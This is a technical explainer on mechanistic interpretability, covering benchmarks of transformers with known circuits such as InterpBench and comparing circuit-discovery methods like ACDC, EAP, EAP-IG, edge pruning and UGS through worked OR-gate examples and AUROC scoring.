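Trained networks seem to store more features than they have directions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to bring this into compiled models by shrinking the residual stream from D directions to a smaller number d. Every component reads from and writes to the smaller stream through a single matrix W. Gradient descent adjusts only W. The training loss adds the error in the final output to the squared differences between the layer outputs of the compressed and original models.

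The fraction model needed only 6 of its 14 directions to perform as well as before. With 8, it mostly kept separate directions for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, dropped those for the irrelevant tokens a, b and c, and represented positions with overlapping directions. This is roughly what earlier work on superposition would predict.

On sorting, the compressed model matched the original compiled model less closely. The program counts how many numbers are smaller than each number and uses that count as the number's target position. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original stayed around 0.8, where 1 means that they point the same way. The outputs differed because the compiled model has a separate direction for each possible target position, while the compressed model had begun to store the position as a single number.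 As a result, the compiler's labels no longer described the compressed model exactly.

Compression also leaves the rest of the network unchanged. A component whose weights are all zero keeps them at zero, so a discovery method can still easily rule it out.

### Training a network to follow a program

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) took the second approach and trained new networks to contain the circuits of compiled ones. They started from interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. This method uses resampling ablation as a training signal.

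The method needs a high-level model H that already has the right structure, here the compiled transformer, and a new network L. The experimenter pairs each variable V in H with a component Π(V) in L. Training then draws two inputs, a base b and a source s. Both models run on b, but V and Π(V) take the values they would have on s. The loss is

Σ Loss(H(b, V ← s), L(b, Π(V) ← s)),

where the arrow marks the replaced component and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. The loss is low only if the replacement has the same effect on both models.

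Suppose the fraction program runs on the base input a, x, b, x, but with the values of `is_x` taken from the source input x, x, a, b. Those values are 1, 1, 0, 0, so the program returns 1, 1, 0.67, 0.5. The new network must return the same numbers on the base when its first MLP layer's output is replaced with that layer's output on the source. It can do this only if that output encodes which tokens are x's and the later layers use this information correctly.

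This training never patches the components outside the circuit, so it doesn't directly constrain what each of them does. Suppose two spare heads read the input, and one adds an amount that the other subtracts. Their effects cancel whenever training patches the circuit, so they don't change the loss. But patching only one of these heads changes the output, so a discovery method that does this will report a component that the answer key lists as irrelevant.

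Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second term, the strictness loss. It patches a component U that has no partner in H, and compares the output with y, the correct answer for the base:

Σ Loss(y, L(b, U ← s)).

This pushes the network to ignore whatever varies in U. A third term trains it to give the right answer when nothing is patched. The strict version still allows the outside components to add the same constant on every input.

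The new networks have up to four heads per layer, usually more than their compiled counterparts, so that some heads can be outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main program-based models until, on held-out inputs, each model agreed with its compiled counterpart after every patch inside the circuit, and no patch outside the circuit changed the answer. Training each model took around one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

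### What is in InterpBench

The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 semi-synthetic transformers. Gupta and colleagues trained 85 of them from Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs from examples, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, a separate collection. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, flagging spam keywords and checking whether numbers are prime.

The remaining model has six layers of four heads each and does indirect object identification (IOI). Its circuit is a simplified version of the one in GPT-2 small, with one duplicate token step, one S-inhibition step and one name mover step. Each step corresponds to a whole layer, so this model can't be used to test whether a method picks the right head within a layer.

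The circuits are small. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) annotated 84 circuits that come from programs and found 163 components, an average of fewer than two per circuit. Many of the programs change each token separately, which a single MLP layer can do. For comparison, the IOI circuit, which was found by hand, has 26 heads.

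(Khan and colleagues count 84 models from programs and two for IOI, while Gupta and colleagues count 85 and one. One program, which removes consecutive duplicates, appears in both of InterpBench's task lists, and this may explain part of the difference.)

### Whether the circuit is really there

To check the circuits in the 16 main models and the IOI model, Gupta and colleagues patched one component at a time with its value on another input and recorded how often the answer changed. In 11 of the 16 main models, patching any component of the circuit changed the answer every time. Patching a component outside the circuit changed it at most 9 percent of the time, and in most models almost never. Models trained without the strictness loss failed this test because some components outside their circuits had large effects.

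This separation is much cleaner than in GPT-2 small. In the same test there, heads in the published IOI circuit changed the answer 2.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 percent for heads outside it, and some heads outside the circuit had a larger effect than some inside it.

The known circuits are still an imperfect standard for scoring methods. One of the programs returns its input, and its circuit includes a component that had no measurable effect when patched. A method would score lower for leaving this component out, even though leaving it out is reasonable.

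Replacing single components with their average output confirmed the first result, but replacing them with zero had large effects outside the circuit, up to 43 percent in the fraction model and 100 percent in a related model that compares opening and closing tokens. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Some of these effects could come from the constants that strict training permits, which zero ablation removes and the other two ablations largely preserve.

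The most serious result comes from the usual test of faithfulness, which ablates everything outside the circuit at once. When the outside components were replaced with their average values, the 14 models that output categories had accuracies between 63 and 100 percent. The fraction model's accuracy was 0 percent when answers had to be within 0.05 of the correct value. It rose to 84 percent with a tolerance of 0.25 and 99 percent with a tolerance of 0.5. But the correct fraction is always between 0 and 1, so always answering 0.5 would score 100 percent at the widest tolerance.

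Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to the ablation, which can push activations far outside their normal range when it is applied to many components at once. That is plausible, and the same thing happens in ordinary models. The drop still means that a discovery method could find the correct circuit for the fraction program but wrongly reject it after a faithfulness test.

The original training may have contributed, because it patched only one outside component at a time. Two components could then have learned to compensate for each other, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. To discourage this in the 69 models added later, the researchers patched a random half of the outside components together. In one of these models, a new version of the fraction model for longer inputs, 99.98 percent of patches to outside components left the answer unchanged.

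### Whether the weights are realistic

The realism checks compare three kinds of model: compiled transformers, semi-synthetic ones, and "natural" ones that learned the same task by ordinary training. The first check compares their weight distributions. For the fraction program, the KL divergence between the weight histograms of the compiled and natural models was 6.87, compared with 0.16 between the semi-synthetic and natural models. The semi-synthetic model therefore avoids the most obvious oddity of compiled models, their large number of zero weights. However, a histogram doesn't show how the weights are arranged, so shuffling the entries of a matrix would destroy the circuit without changing the histogram.

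The second check is closer to how people use the benchmark. The researchers ran ACDC on all three kinds of model at a range of thresholds, ablated the components it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across five programs, the accuracies of the semi-synthetic and natural models correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for the compiled and natural models. The circuits in semi-synthetic models also tended to be harder for ACDC to recover than those in compiled models.

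These results support the claim that semi-synthetic models are better test cases than compiled ones. They are much weaker evidence about language models, because the natural models in the comparison were also tiny networks that each learned one algorithmic task. A language model performs a huge number of tasks with the same components. Gupta and colleagues note that their models have too few features to show superposition, and they list having only one circuit per model as a limitation.

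The training procedure also makes the circuit easier to find. It concentrates each step of the program in a component chosen in advance and pushes every other component to be irrelevant. Ordinary training does neither, and the results on GPT-2 small suggest that it spreads computation more widely across components.

Gupta and colleagues argue that InterpBench is still useful, because a method that can't find the circuit in such an easy setting won't give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model. My reservation is that the models may also be difficult in unusual ways. Their gradients are very small, possibly because training continued until the scores were perfect. Gradient-based methods may therefore do badly on InterpBench for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere, which can distort a ranking of methods.

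### More programs and more variants

Writing RASP programs by hand limits how many models researchers can build, so Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated programs at random in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. They compiled about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines with Tracr, then trained another transformer to reconstruct each program from the compiled model's weights. Its output was functionally equivalent to the original 73 percent of the time.

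The collection is less varied than its size suggests. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60 percent gave the same outputs as another program on all 1,000 test inputs, though only about 5 percent had identical code. Thurnherr and Riesen doubt that their decompiler would work on ordinary models, whose weights are dense and far less orderly.

Models with known circuits can also test whether a similarity measure distinguishes different algorithms for the same task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Using InterpBench's training technique, they made 100 variants of each, for a total of 600 models with nearly the same behavior and known differences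 in algorithm. Their similarity measure, which compares the models' internal representations, averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Ordinary trained models could not have provided this test, because nobody would know whether two of them used the same algorithm.

### Agents that explain a known circuit

Khan and colleagues used InterpBench to test agents on circuits that they are less likely to have memorized than the IOI circuit. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, gives an agent a circuit and a few input-output examples. The agent has to explain what each component does and what task the model performs. For the fraction program, the agent should find that the first MLP layer marks the x's and that an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

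The agent examines a component, proposes a role for it and writes code to test the proposal by patching or ablation. If the test fails, it can revise its proposal, for up to three rounds. The researchers then compare its answers with the original RASP program. One measure is how often it assigns components to the correct role out of five broad ones. Always guessing the most common role would score 44 percent.

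Khan and colleagues also tested three of the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Some of the circuit's ten components look important but have little causal effect. Human raters judged the explanations.

| Model behind the agent | Component roles correct | Tasks correct | Llama components fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1 of 10 |
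| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | not tested |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at identifying tasks on the benchmark and worst on the real circuit. It often treated a component as a cause because the component's activity was correlated with the answer. The benchmark rarely exposes this mistake, since nearly every component in its circuits does affect the answer. Ten components from one circuit are too few to settle which agent is better, but the result is a reason not to use benchmark scores to predict how agents will perform on larger models.

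### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also train models whose circuits are easier to read, without choosing the circuits beforehand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could connect to only a few others, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

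"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" uses 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. The circuit for each task is the smallest set of nodes found that can still do it when every other node is fixed at its average value. Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit that chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another records which kind each one is, and a later attention head uses the first to find the opening mark and the second to copy its kind.

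These circuits can't serve as an answer key the way a RASP program can, because the researchers had to find them with their own pruning algorithm, which they acknowledge leaves in a few nodes with negligible effect. If another method returned a different circuit, someone would have to investigate which was right. This is at least feasible when there are nine edges to check. Interpreting each of the three circuits the researchers studied by hand took one person about a day.

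Researchers also tested an explanation by using it to predict a mistake. One model decides how to close a nested list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text so far. A longer list should dilute the signal and cause the model to close the list as if it were not nested. The full model failed in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*

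A 2026 follow-up examines individual weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary dense models. The main obstacle is that weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

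## How the discovery methods search for a circuit

Given a model, a task and pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, a discovery method selects which edges to keep. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges, and each can be in or out, so there are too many possible circuits to test them all. ACDC tests edges one at a time and deletes those that seem unimportant. Edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants use gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once. Learned-mask methods give each component or edge a trainable number and choose the circuit by optimizing those numbers.

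Researchers began using these methods for circuit discovery in 2023 and 2024 and still use them as baselines. CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, contains thirteen discovery algorithms. Its developers have tested six of them most widely, including ACDC, EAP and EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), and they recommend EAP-IG as the default.

### Two parents, either of which is enough

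A tiny circuit shows how differently the methods behave. Two parent nodes, A and B, feed an output y:

y = A + B − AB

Both parents are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and both vary linearly with the input in between. The formula is an OR gate, so y is 1 if either parent is 1 and 0 if both are 0. The true circuit contains both edges because both parents carry the signal. But patching either parent alone leaves y at 1. For example, with A set to 0 and B left at 1, y = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Below, the error of a circuit is 1 − y, which is how far its output falls short of the clean output.

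Trained models contain something similar, such as the backup name movers in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Conmy and colleagues also built an OR gate into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and ran three discovery methods on it, so their experiments can confirm part of the arithmetic below. Their gate uses a slightly different formula and zero ablation but has the same inputs and outputs.

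### ACDC deletes one edge at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) starts with the whole model as its circuit and works backwards from the output. Let G be the full model, H the current circuit and τ a threshold that the researcher chooses.

1. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
2. Take the next node and go through the edges that enter it.
3. Remove one edge temporarily, by replacing what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. Call the result H′.
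4. Delete the edge for good if KL(G, H′) − KL(G, H) < τ. Otherwise put it back.
5. Continue until every node has had its turn.

Here KL(G, H) is the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit, averaged over the prompts. ACDC compares each new circuit with the current one, which already lacks the edges deleted earlier. This is the main difference from patching each edge separately in an otherwise intact model, and it matters for the OR gate.

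Suppose ACDC tests A first, with any threshold between 0 and 1. Corrupting A leaves y at 1, so the error does not rise and ACDC deletes the edge from A. It then corrupts B as well, which lowers y to 0 and raises the error by 1, so ACDC keeps the edge from B. The resulting circuit has only B as a parent, but it would have only A if ACDC had tested B first. In Conmy and colleagues' experiment, ACDC likewise found only one of the two heads.

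The returned circuit reproduces the clean output perfectly, so no one would notice the mistake without knowing that A belongs there. The order of testing can matter in trained models too. Conmy and colleagues normally tested later layers before earlier ones and, within each layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. On the induction task, they got better results by testing the lower-numbered heads in each layer first.

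The algorithm needs roughly one forward pass (one run of the model, from input to output) over all the prompts for each edge it tests. Because it tests each edge once, the number of passes is proportional to the number of edges, which grows at most with the square of the number of nodes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) incorrectly describes this growth as exponential in the number of nodes. On an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, one IOI run took 8 minutes when Conmy and colleagues treated each head as a single node. When they split heads into queries, keys and values and used thresholds that kept more than a tenth of the edges, some runs took several hours.

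### EAP estimates every patch from one gradient

Activation patching is slow because each edge needs its own run. Nanda's attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate, and Syed and colleagues applied it to every edge of the model. The estimate uses the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes when each activation changes slightly.

For an edge from node u to node v, EAP computes

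score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(clean).

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input of v. The loss is usually the task metric with its sign reversed, so a positive score means corrupting the edge should hurt performance. For example, if corrupting the prompt changes a head's output by (2, −1) and the gradient at the receiving node is (0.3, 0.1), the estimated rise in the loss is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

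The calculation takes little compute because the input to v is a sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, and the gradient is the same for every term of that sum. EAP can therefore score all the edges between senders and receivers using one gradient per receiver and one difference per sender. It needs one forward pass on the clean prompts, one on the corrupted prompts, and one backward pass to compute all the gradients, regardless of how many edges the model has.

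EAP assumes that the slope at the clean prompt stays constant all the way to the corrupted one. For the OR gate, the slope of y is 1 − B with respect to A and 1 − A with respect to B. A and B are both 1 at the clean prompt, so both slopes are 0. EAP therefore gives both edges a score of 0 and finds neither parent. Conmy and colleagues' experiment predates EAP, but it included HISP, a gradient-based method for scoring nodes, which also missed both heads.

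Zero gradients also prevent EAP from using KL divergence as its loss. The clean model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues used task metrics such as logit difference instead.

Even when the slope isn't zero, the estimate can be poor. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the measured effects of patching the same edges and found a weak match (R² = 0.27). EAP also tended to overestimate effects by about a factor of two. For the edges with the largest discrepancies, they found that the loss levels off between the clean and corrupted values, so the slope at the start exaggerates the total change.

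Once the edges are scored, a method must choose which ones to keep. Syed and colleagues keep the k edges with the largest absolute scores, but some of these may be disconnected from the input or the output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, build the circuit starting from the output. At each step, they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. This guarantees a path to the output but not from the input, so they then remove any node left with no incoming edges.

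This last step can remove the entire circuit. In one task, GPT-2 small must match a verb to its subject ("The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are"). EAP scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, so removing unconnected nodes left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges.

### EAP-IG averages the gradient between the prompts

Hanna and colleagues' remedy for zero slopes comes from integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring which parts of an input matter. EAP-IG measures the slope at several points between the two prompts. It can't mix words, so it mixes their embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the model. With e for the clean embeddings and e′ for the corrupted ones, the score is

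score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to m.

The formula uses the same difference in activations as EAP, but it replaces the gradient at the clean prompt with the average gradient over m blends. When m = 1, the only blend is the clean prompt, so the formula reduces to EAP.

In the OR gate, both parents equal the fraction α of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, so the slope for either parent is 1 − α. With m = 5 the calculation is:

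| Blend, α | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Slope for B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Each parent gets a score of 0.4. As the number of steps increases, each score approaches 0.5, so their sum approaches the full change in the output. EAP-IG is therefore the first of these methods to find both parents.

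It does so by departing from the patching effect that EAP was meant to estimate. Patching A alone has a measured effect of 0, so a score of 0.5 is a bad estimate of that effect but a better guide to the circuit. Hanna and colleagues found something comparable in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores correlated better than EAP's with the measured patching effects, at above 0.8 on each of the six tasks, but were not consistently closer to them. EAP-IG also agreed better with activation patching on roughly the top 50 edges, but not on the ranking as a whole.

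The blends differ from the clean prompt, so their KL divergence from it has a usable gradient. This lets researchers run EAP-IG on tasks that have no obvious wrong answer to compare with the right one.

EAP-IG needs m forward and backward passes instead of one. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit for greater-than, but three or more gave similar results, and they settled on five to be safe. They also tried averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts, without any blends. This did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. For the OR gate, this average is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

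EAP-IG scores do not show how the parents combine. For an AND gate, y = AB, with the same clean and corrupted values, the slope for each parent is α instead of 1 − α, but its average is again 0.5. Corrupting either parent alone sets the AND gate's output to 0 but leaves the OR gate's output unchanged. The scores also sum to the total change in output here only because both parents change linearly with the input. Activations deep inside a transformer generally don't, and a blend of two sentences may put the model in a state that no real sentence produces.

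### Learned masks search for a whole circuit

ACDC commits to each deletion as it goes, and the gradient methods score each edge as if it were the only one to change. Learned masks consider all the choices together. Each component or edge gets a number z between 0 and 1. At z = 1 it carries its clean activation, at z = 0 the corrupted one, and in between a mixture:

z × clean + (1 − z) × corrupted.

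Training adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights. The objective combines the difference between the masked and full models' outputs with a penalty or target that pushes masks towards 0. After training, the researcher rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

For the OR gate with a penalty of 0.1 per edge, the objective is the error plus 0.1 times the sum of the two masks. It has these values:

| Edges kept | Error, 1 − y | Penalty | Total |
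|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The best solution keeps only one parent, because the objective rewards the smallest circuit that gives the right output. ACDC loses the other parent because of the order of its search, but here even a perfect search would lose it. Finding the smallest such circuit therefore conflicts with finding a complete one whenever a model contains backups.

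**Subnetwork probing** is the oldest of the three main versions. Cao, Sanh and Rush developed it in 2021 to find a part of a network from which a simple classifier could still extract linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuit discovery by dropping the classifier, using KL divergence as the error measure, and mixing in corrupted activations instead of zeros.

Conmy and colleagues' version of subnetwork probing puts masks on nodes, so it can't choose between edges, and every connection between two surviving nodes counts as part of the circuit. In the OR experiment, it found only one of the two heads, along with several nodes that didn't belong. Conmy and colleagues also ran it on networks with scrambled weights, searching for a subnetwork that would imitate the original model. There should be nothing to find in such a network, but subnetwork probing still reduced the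 divergence to some extent. An optimizer with many adjustable masks can therefore assemble the right output from parts that never produced it before.

**Edge pruning** puts the masks on edges. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, compute the input to node i as

inputᵢ = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ],

where yⱼ is the output of an earlier node j in the masked run and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt.

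If the masks were ordinary numbers, training could settle on values such as 0.5, which keep an edge only partly and change when rounded to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore draw each mask at random during training from a hard concrete distribution. They take a random value between 0 and 1, stretch the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many draws are then exactly 0 or 1, while the rest still have a gradient. For each edge, training adjusts a parameter that makes high or low draws more likely.

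In edge pruning, the researcher chooses how sparse the circuit should be, and training gradually raises the target sparsity from zero to that level. Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching very sparse circuits with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node that can switch off all of the node's outgoing edges at once. This removes unimportant parts faster.

A target size avoids a fixed penalty per edge, but it doesn't solve the OR problem. Once A is in the circuit, the output is already right, so adding B improves the result no more than adding an irrelevant edge.

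**Uniform gradient sampling (UGS)** gives each edge an estimated probability θ of belonging to the circuit. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set w = θ(1 − θ) and draw the edge's mask for each prompt as follows:

- with probability w, any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely;
- with probability θ − w/2, exactly 1;
- with probability 1 − θ − w/2, exactly 0.

An edge with θ = 0.5 gets an intermediate mask 25 percent of the time, and is fully in or fully out 37.5 percent of the time each. At θ = 0.9, the mask is intermediate 9 percent of the time, fully in 85.5 percent and fully out 5.5 percent, so edges whose status is still uncertain get intermediate masks more often. UGS updates θ using only the gradients from runs with an intermediate mask. Averaged over all mask values from 0 to 1, the slope of the loss equals the difference in loss between leaving the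 edge out and putting it in. UGS therefore estimates the effect of the whole change, with the other edges randomly in or out.

This randomness helps with the OR gate at first. A makes a difference only when B is missing, so the average benefit of including A is 1 − θ, where θ is B's probability of being included. If both probabilities start at 0.5, including A has a benefit of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, so its probability rises, and B's rises with it. When both reach 0.9, the benefit equals the penalty, but this balance is unstable. If B's probability happens to rise to 0.92, the benefit of including A drops to 0.08, so A's probability falls, which increases the benefit of including B. Training eventually keeps one parent and drops the other, although a researcher who stopped early and rounded the probabilities at 0.5 would keep both.

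UGS can also learn what to put in place of the missing edges. Li and Janson argue that a corrupted activation can feed misleading information to later components as well as remove information. Their optimal ablation uses a constant for each node, chosen so that the model performs as well as possible without that node's real output. UGS trains these constants alongside the edge probabilities. ACDC and EAP can't do this, because the best constants depend on which other edges are missing and would have to be learned again for every candidate circuit. The benchmark paper *MIB* (2025) describes a compromise that replaces the corrupted activation with a constant learned separately for each component before the search begins. Because those constants are learned with only one component missing, they may not be the best choice when nearly everything outside a small circuit is missing.

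### Why methods miss components that work against the behavior

The negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name. They belong in the IOI circuit because they affect the choice between the names, but a search can easily discard them as irrelevant.

The simplest reason a method misses negative heads is its metric. Removing a negative head raises the logit difference, so it counts as an improvement if the metric rewards a high logit difference. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did not recover the negative name movers at any threshold when it used logit difference.

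With KL divergence, which also penalizes a circuit for doing better than the full model, ACDC found negative heads only at very small thresholds. With τ = 0.0575, it returned nine heads, all in the published circuit and none of them negative. With τ = 0.004, it returned 443 edges, including some between negative heads. It also returned many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

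One possible reason is that removing a negative head can make up for missing positive ones. Suppose a strong head adds 3 to the logit difference, ten weak heads add 0.1 each, and a negative head subtracts 1, for a total of 3. Take the distance from this total as a simple stand-in for KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.15. If the search reaches the weak heads first, it deletes them one by one, because each deletion increases the distance by only 0.1. This leaves a total of 2. The search then deletes the negative head too, because doing so brings the total back to 3. The final circuit has one head and exactly the right logit difference, although eleven heads that affected the output are gone. The training objective for a learned mask favors the same solution, because it removes eleven components without adding error.

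Conmy and colleagues tried having ACDC match the full model's logit difference instead of maximizing it, but the results were unstable. When the current circuit scores above the full model, ACDC discards components that it would keep if the circuit scored below the full model. They also tried deleting an edge only when its removal barely changed the metric in either direction, but on IOI this worked even worse than plain logit difference.

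A simple partial remedy for the gradient methods is to rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, as Syed and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues do. Hanna and colleagues point out that choosing only the highest positive scores would produce a circuit that performs the task better but describes the model less well. On a task where the model must name a thing's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), they found that EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a circuit that fully matched the model's performance, while circuits based on real patching scores did not. Still, they suspected that it did so by leaving out important heads that lower performance.

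*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method, CD-T, recovers negative heads well. CD-T splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen source node and a part that does not, then uses algebraic rules to follow both parts forward through the model. It does not use gradients. The researcher chooses what counts as the source's contribution, often the deviation from the node's average output.

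### Choosing a method

For a small model, such as the four-layer docstring model or a compiled transformer, ACDC is affordable and its decisions are easy to follow, because each one rests on an actual patch. On GPT-2 small, the choice depends on how many prompts the task needs. Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on IOI with one Nvidia H100 graphics processor:

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
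|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | not run |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes |

Edge pruning takes nearly the same time however many examples it uses, because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps. It therefore suits behaviors that need many varied examples, while EAP is the obvious choice for a quick look at a few hundred examples. EAP-IG with five steps takes about five times as long as EAP, but still under two minutes for 200 prompts.

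ACDC becomes impractical on large models. CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, has 3.88 million edges in Bhaskar and colleagues' graph. Testing them all would take about 26 days at the speed in the table for 200 prompts on GPT-2 small, and each run of CodeLlama-13B is much slower because the model is over 100 times larger. The gradient methods need no extra passes as the number of edges grows, so they are the natural starting point.

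Memory is the main obstacle to edge pruning. An ordinary transformer adds each component's output to the residual stream and can then discard it. With edge masks, every node receives its own mixture of the earlier outputs, so the program has to store each output separately. In GPT-2 small this means up to 157 vectors per token (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers) instead of one. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100s to run edge pruning on CodeLlama-13B. ACDC needs no gradients, so a researcher with little GPU memory and a lot of time may still prefer it on a model of moderate size.

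EAP and EAP-IG score every edge, so one run is enough to build circuits of any size. ACDC and the learned masks return one circuit for each threshold, penalty or target, so researchers have to repeat the search to compare sizes. Conmy and colleagues, for example, ran subnetwork probing with 32 different penalties.

Edge pruning and UGS are the most direct way to find a small set of edges that reproduces a behavior, because they optimize for this. EAP-IG, with edges ranked by absolute score, is a better starting point for finding everything that contributes, including backups and negative heads. It also helps to patch clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising), which reveals both parents of the OR gate.

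Researchers can also combine methods. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues used EAP to discard most edges and then ran ACDC on the rest, which recovered the published circuit better than EAP alone. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest using EAP the same way before edge pruning. The EAP step should keep more edges than seem necessary, because an edge that EAP wrongly scores at zero is removed before the slower method can test it.

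Most of these methods need corrupted prompts to run in their standard form. For behaviors that have none, CircuitKIT offers CD-T, as well as IBCircuit, which learns masks from clean prompts alone. UGS with optimal ablation is another option because it uses learned constants in place of corrupted activations. However, CircuitKIT's thirteen algorithms don't include UGS or edge pruning.

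## Scoring a discovered circuit against a known or published one

The most direct test of a discovered circuit is to compare it edge by edge with a reference or ground-truth circuit. The usual score is edge AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is a standard measure for binary classifiers.

### From a list of edges to an AUROC

Here the items are edges, and the two classes are inside and outside the comparison circuit. The calculation goes like this:

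1. List the edges of the comparison circuit. Every other edge in the model counts as outside.
2. Run the method at one threshold and take the edges it returns.
3. Compute the true-positive rate, or recall, which is the share of the inside edges that the method returned.
4. Compute the false-positive rate, which is the share of the outside edges that the method returned.
5. Repeat at other thresholds, from an empty circuit up to the full model, and plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate.
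6. Measure the area under the resulting curve.

In a made-up model with ten edges, four belong to the comparison circuit. A method ranks all ten by importance, and those four come 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th.

| Edges kept | Inside | Outside | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

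The area under the full curve (AUROC) is 0.83. Counting pairs gives the same number, because the method ranks the inside edge higher in 20 of the 4 × 6 = 24 possible pairs of an inside edge and an outside edge. The AUROC is therefore the chance that a random inside edge ranks above a random outside edge, so a random ranking scores about 0.5.

With ACDC and the learned masks, each run gives only one point on the plot, so drawing a curve requires choosing how to join the points. Conmy and colleagues joined the best points pessimistically, with the curve moving right before it moves up. This assumes that, between one circuit and the next larger one, all the wrong edges are added before any of the right ones.

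### Why one good circuit can have a bad AUROC

On the greater-than task, ACDC returned 68 edges, all of them in a reference circuit of 262. Its precision (the share of returned edges that are in the reference) is 100 percent, and its recall is 68/262, or 26 percent. The 68 edges still covered all five types of component in the published circuit. That is a good result for someone who wants a short list of places to look, but it leaves out 194 edges that someone who wants the whole mechanism would need, unless many of those are superfluous.

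This circuit is at the far left of the plot, with a false-positive rate of 0 and a true-positive rate of 0.26. If it were the only run, the pessimistic curve would stay at 0.26 until the full model, and the AUROC would be 0.26. The run used probability difference as its metric. Across the whole range of thresholds, runs with that metric had an AUROC of 0.461, which is nominally worse than chance even though this circuit has no wrong edges.

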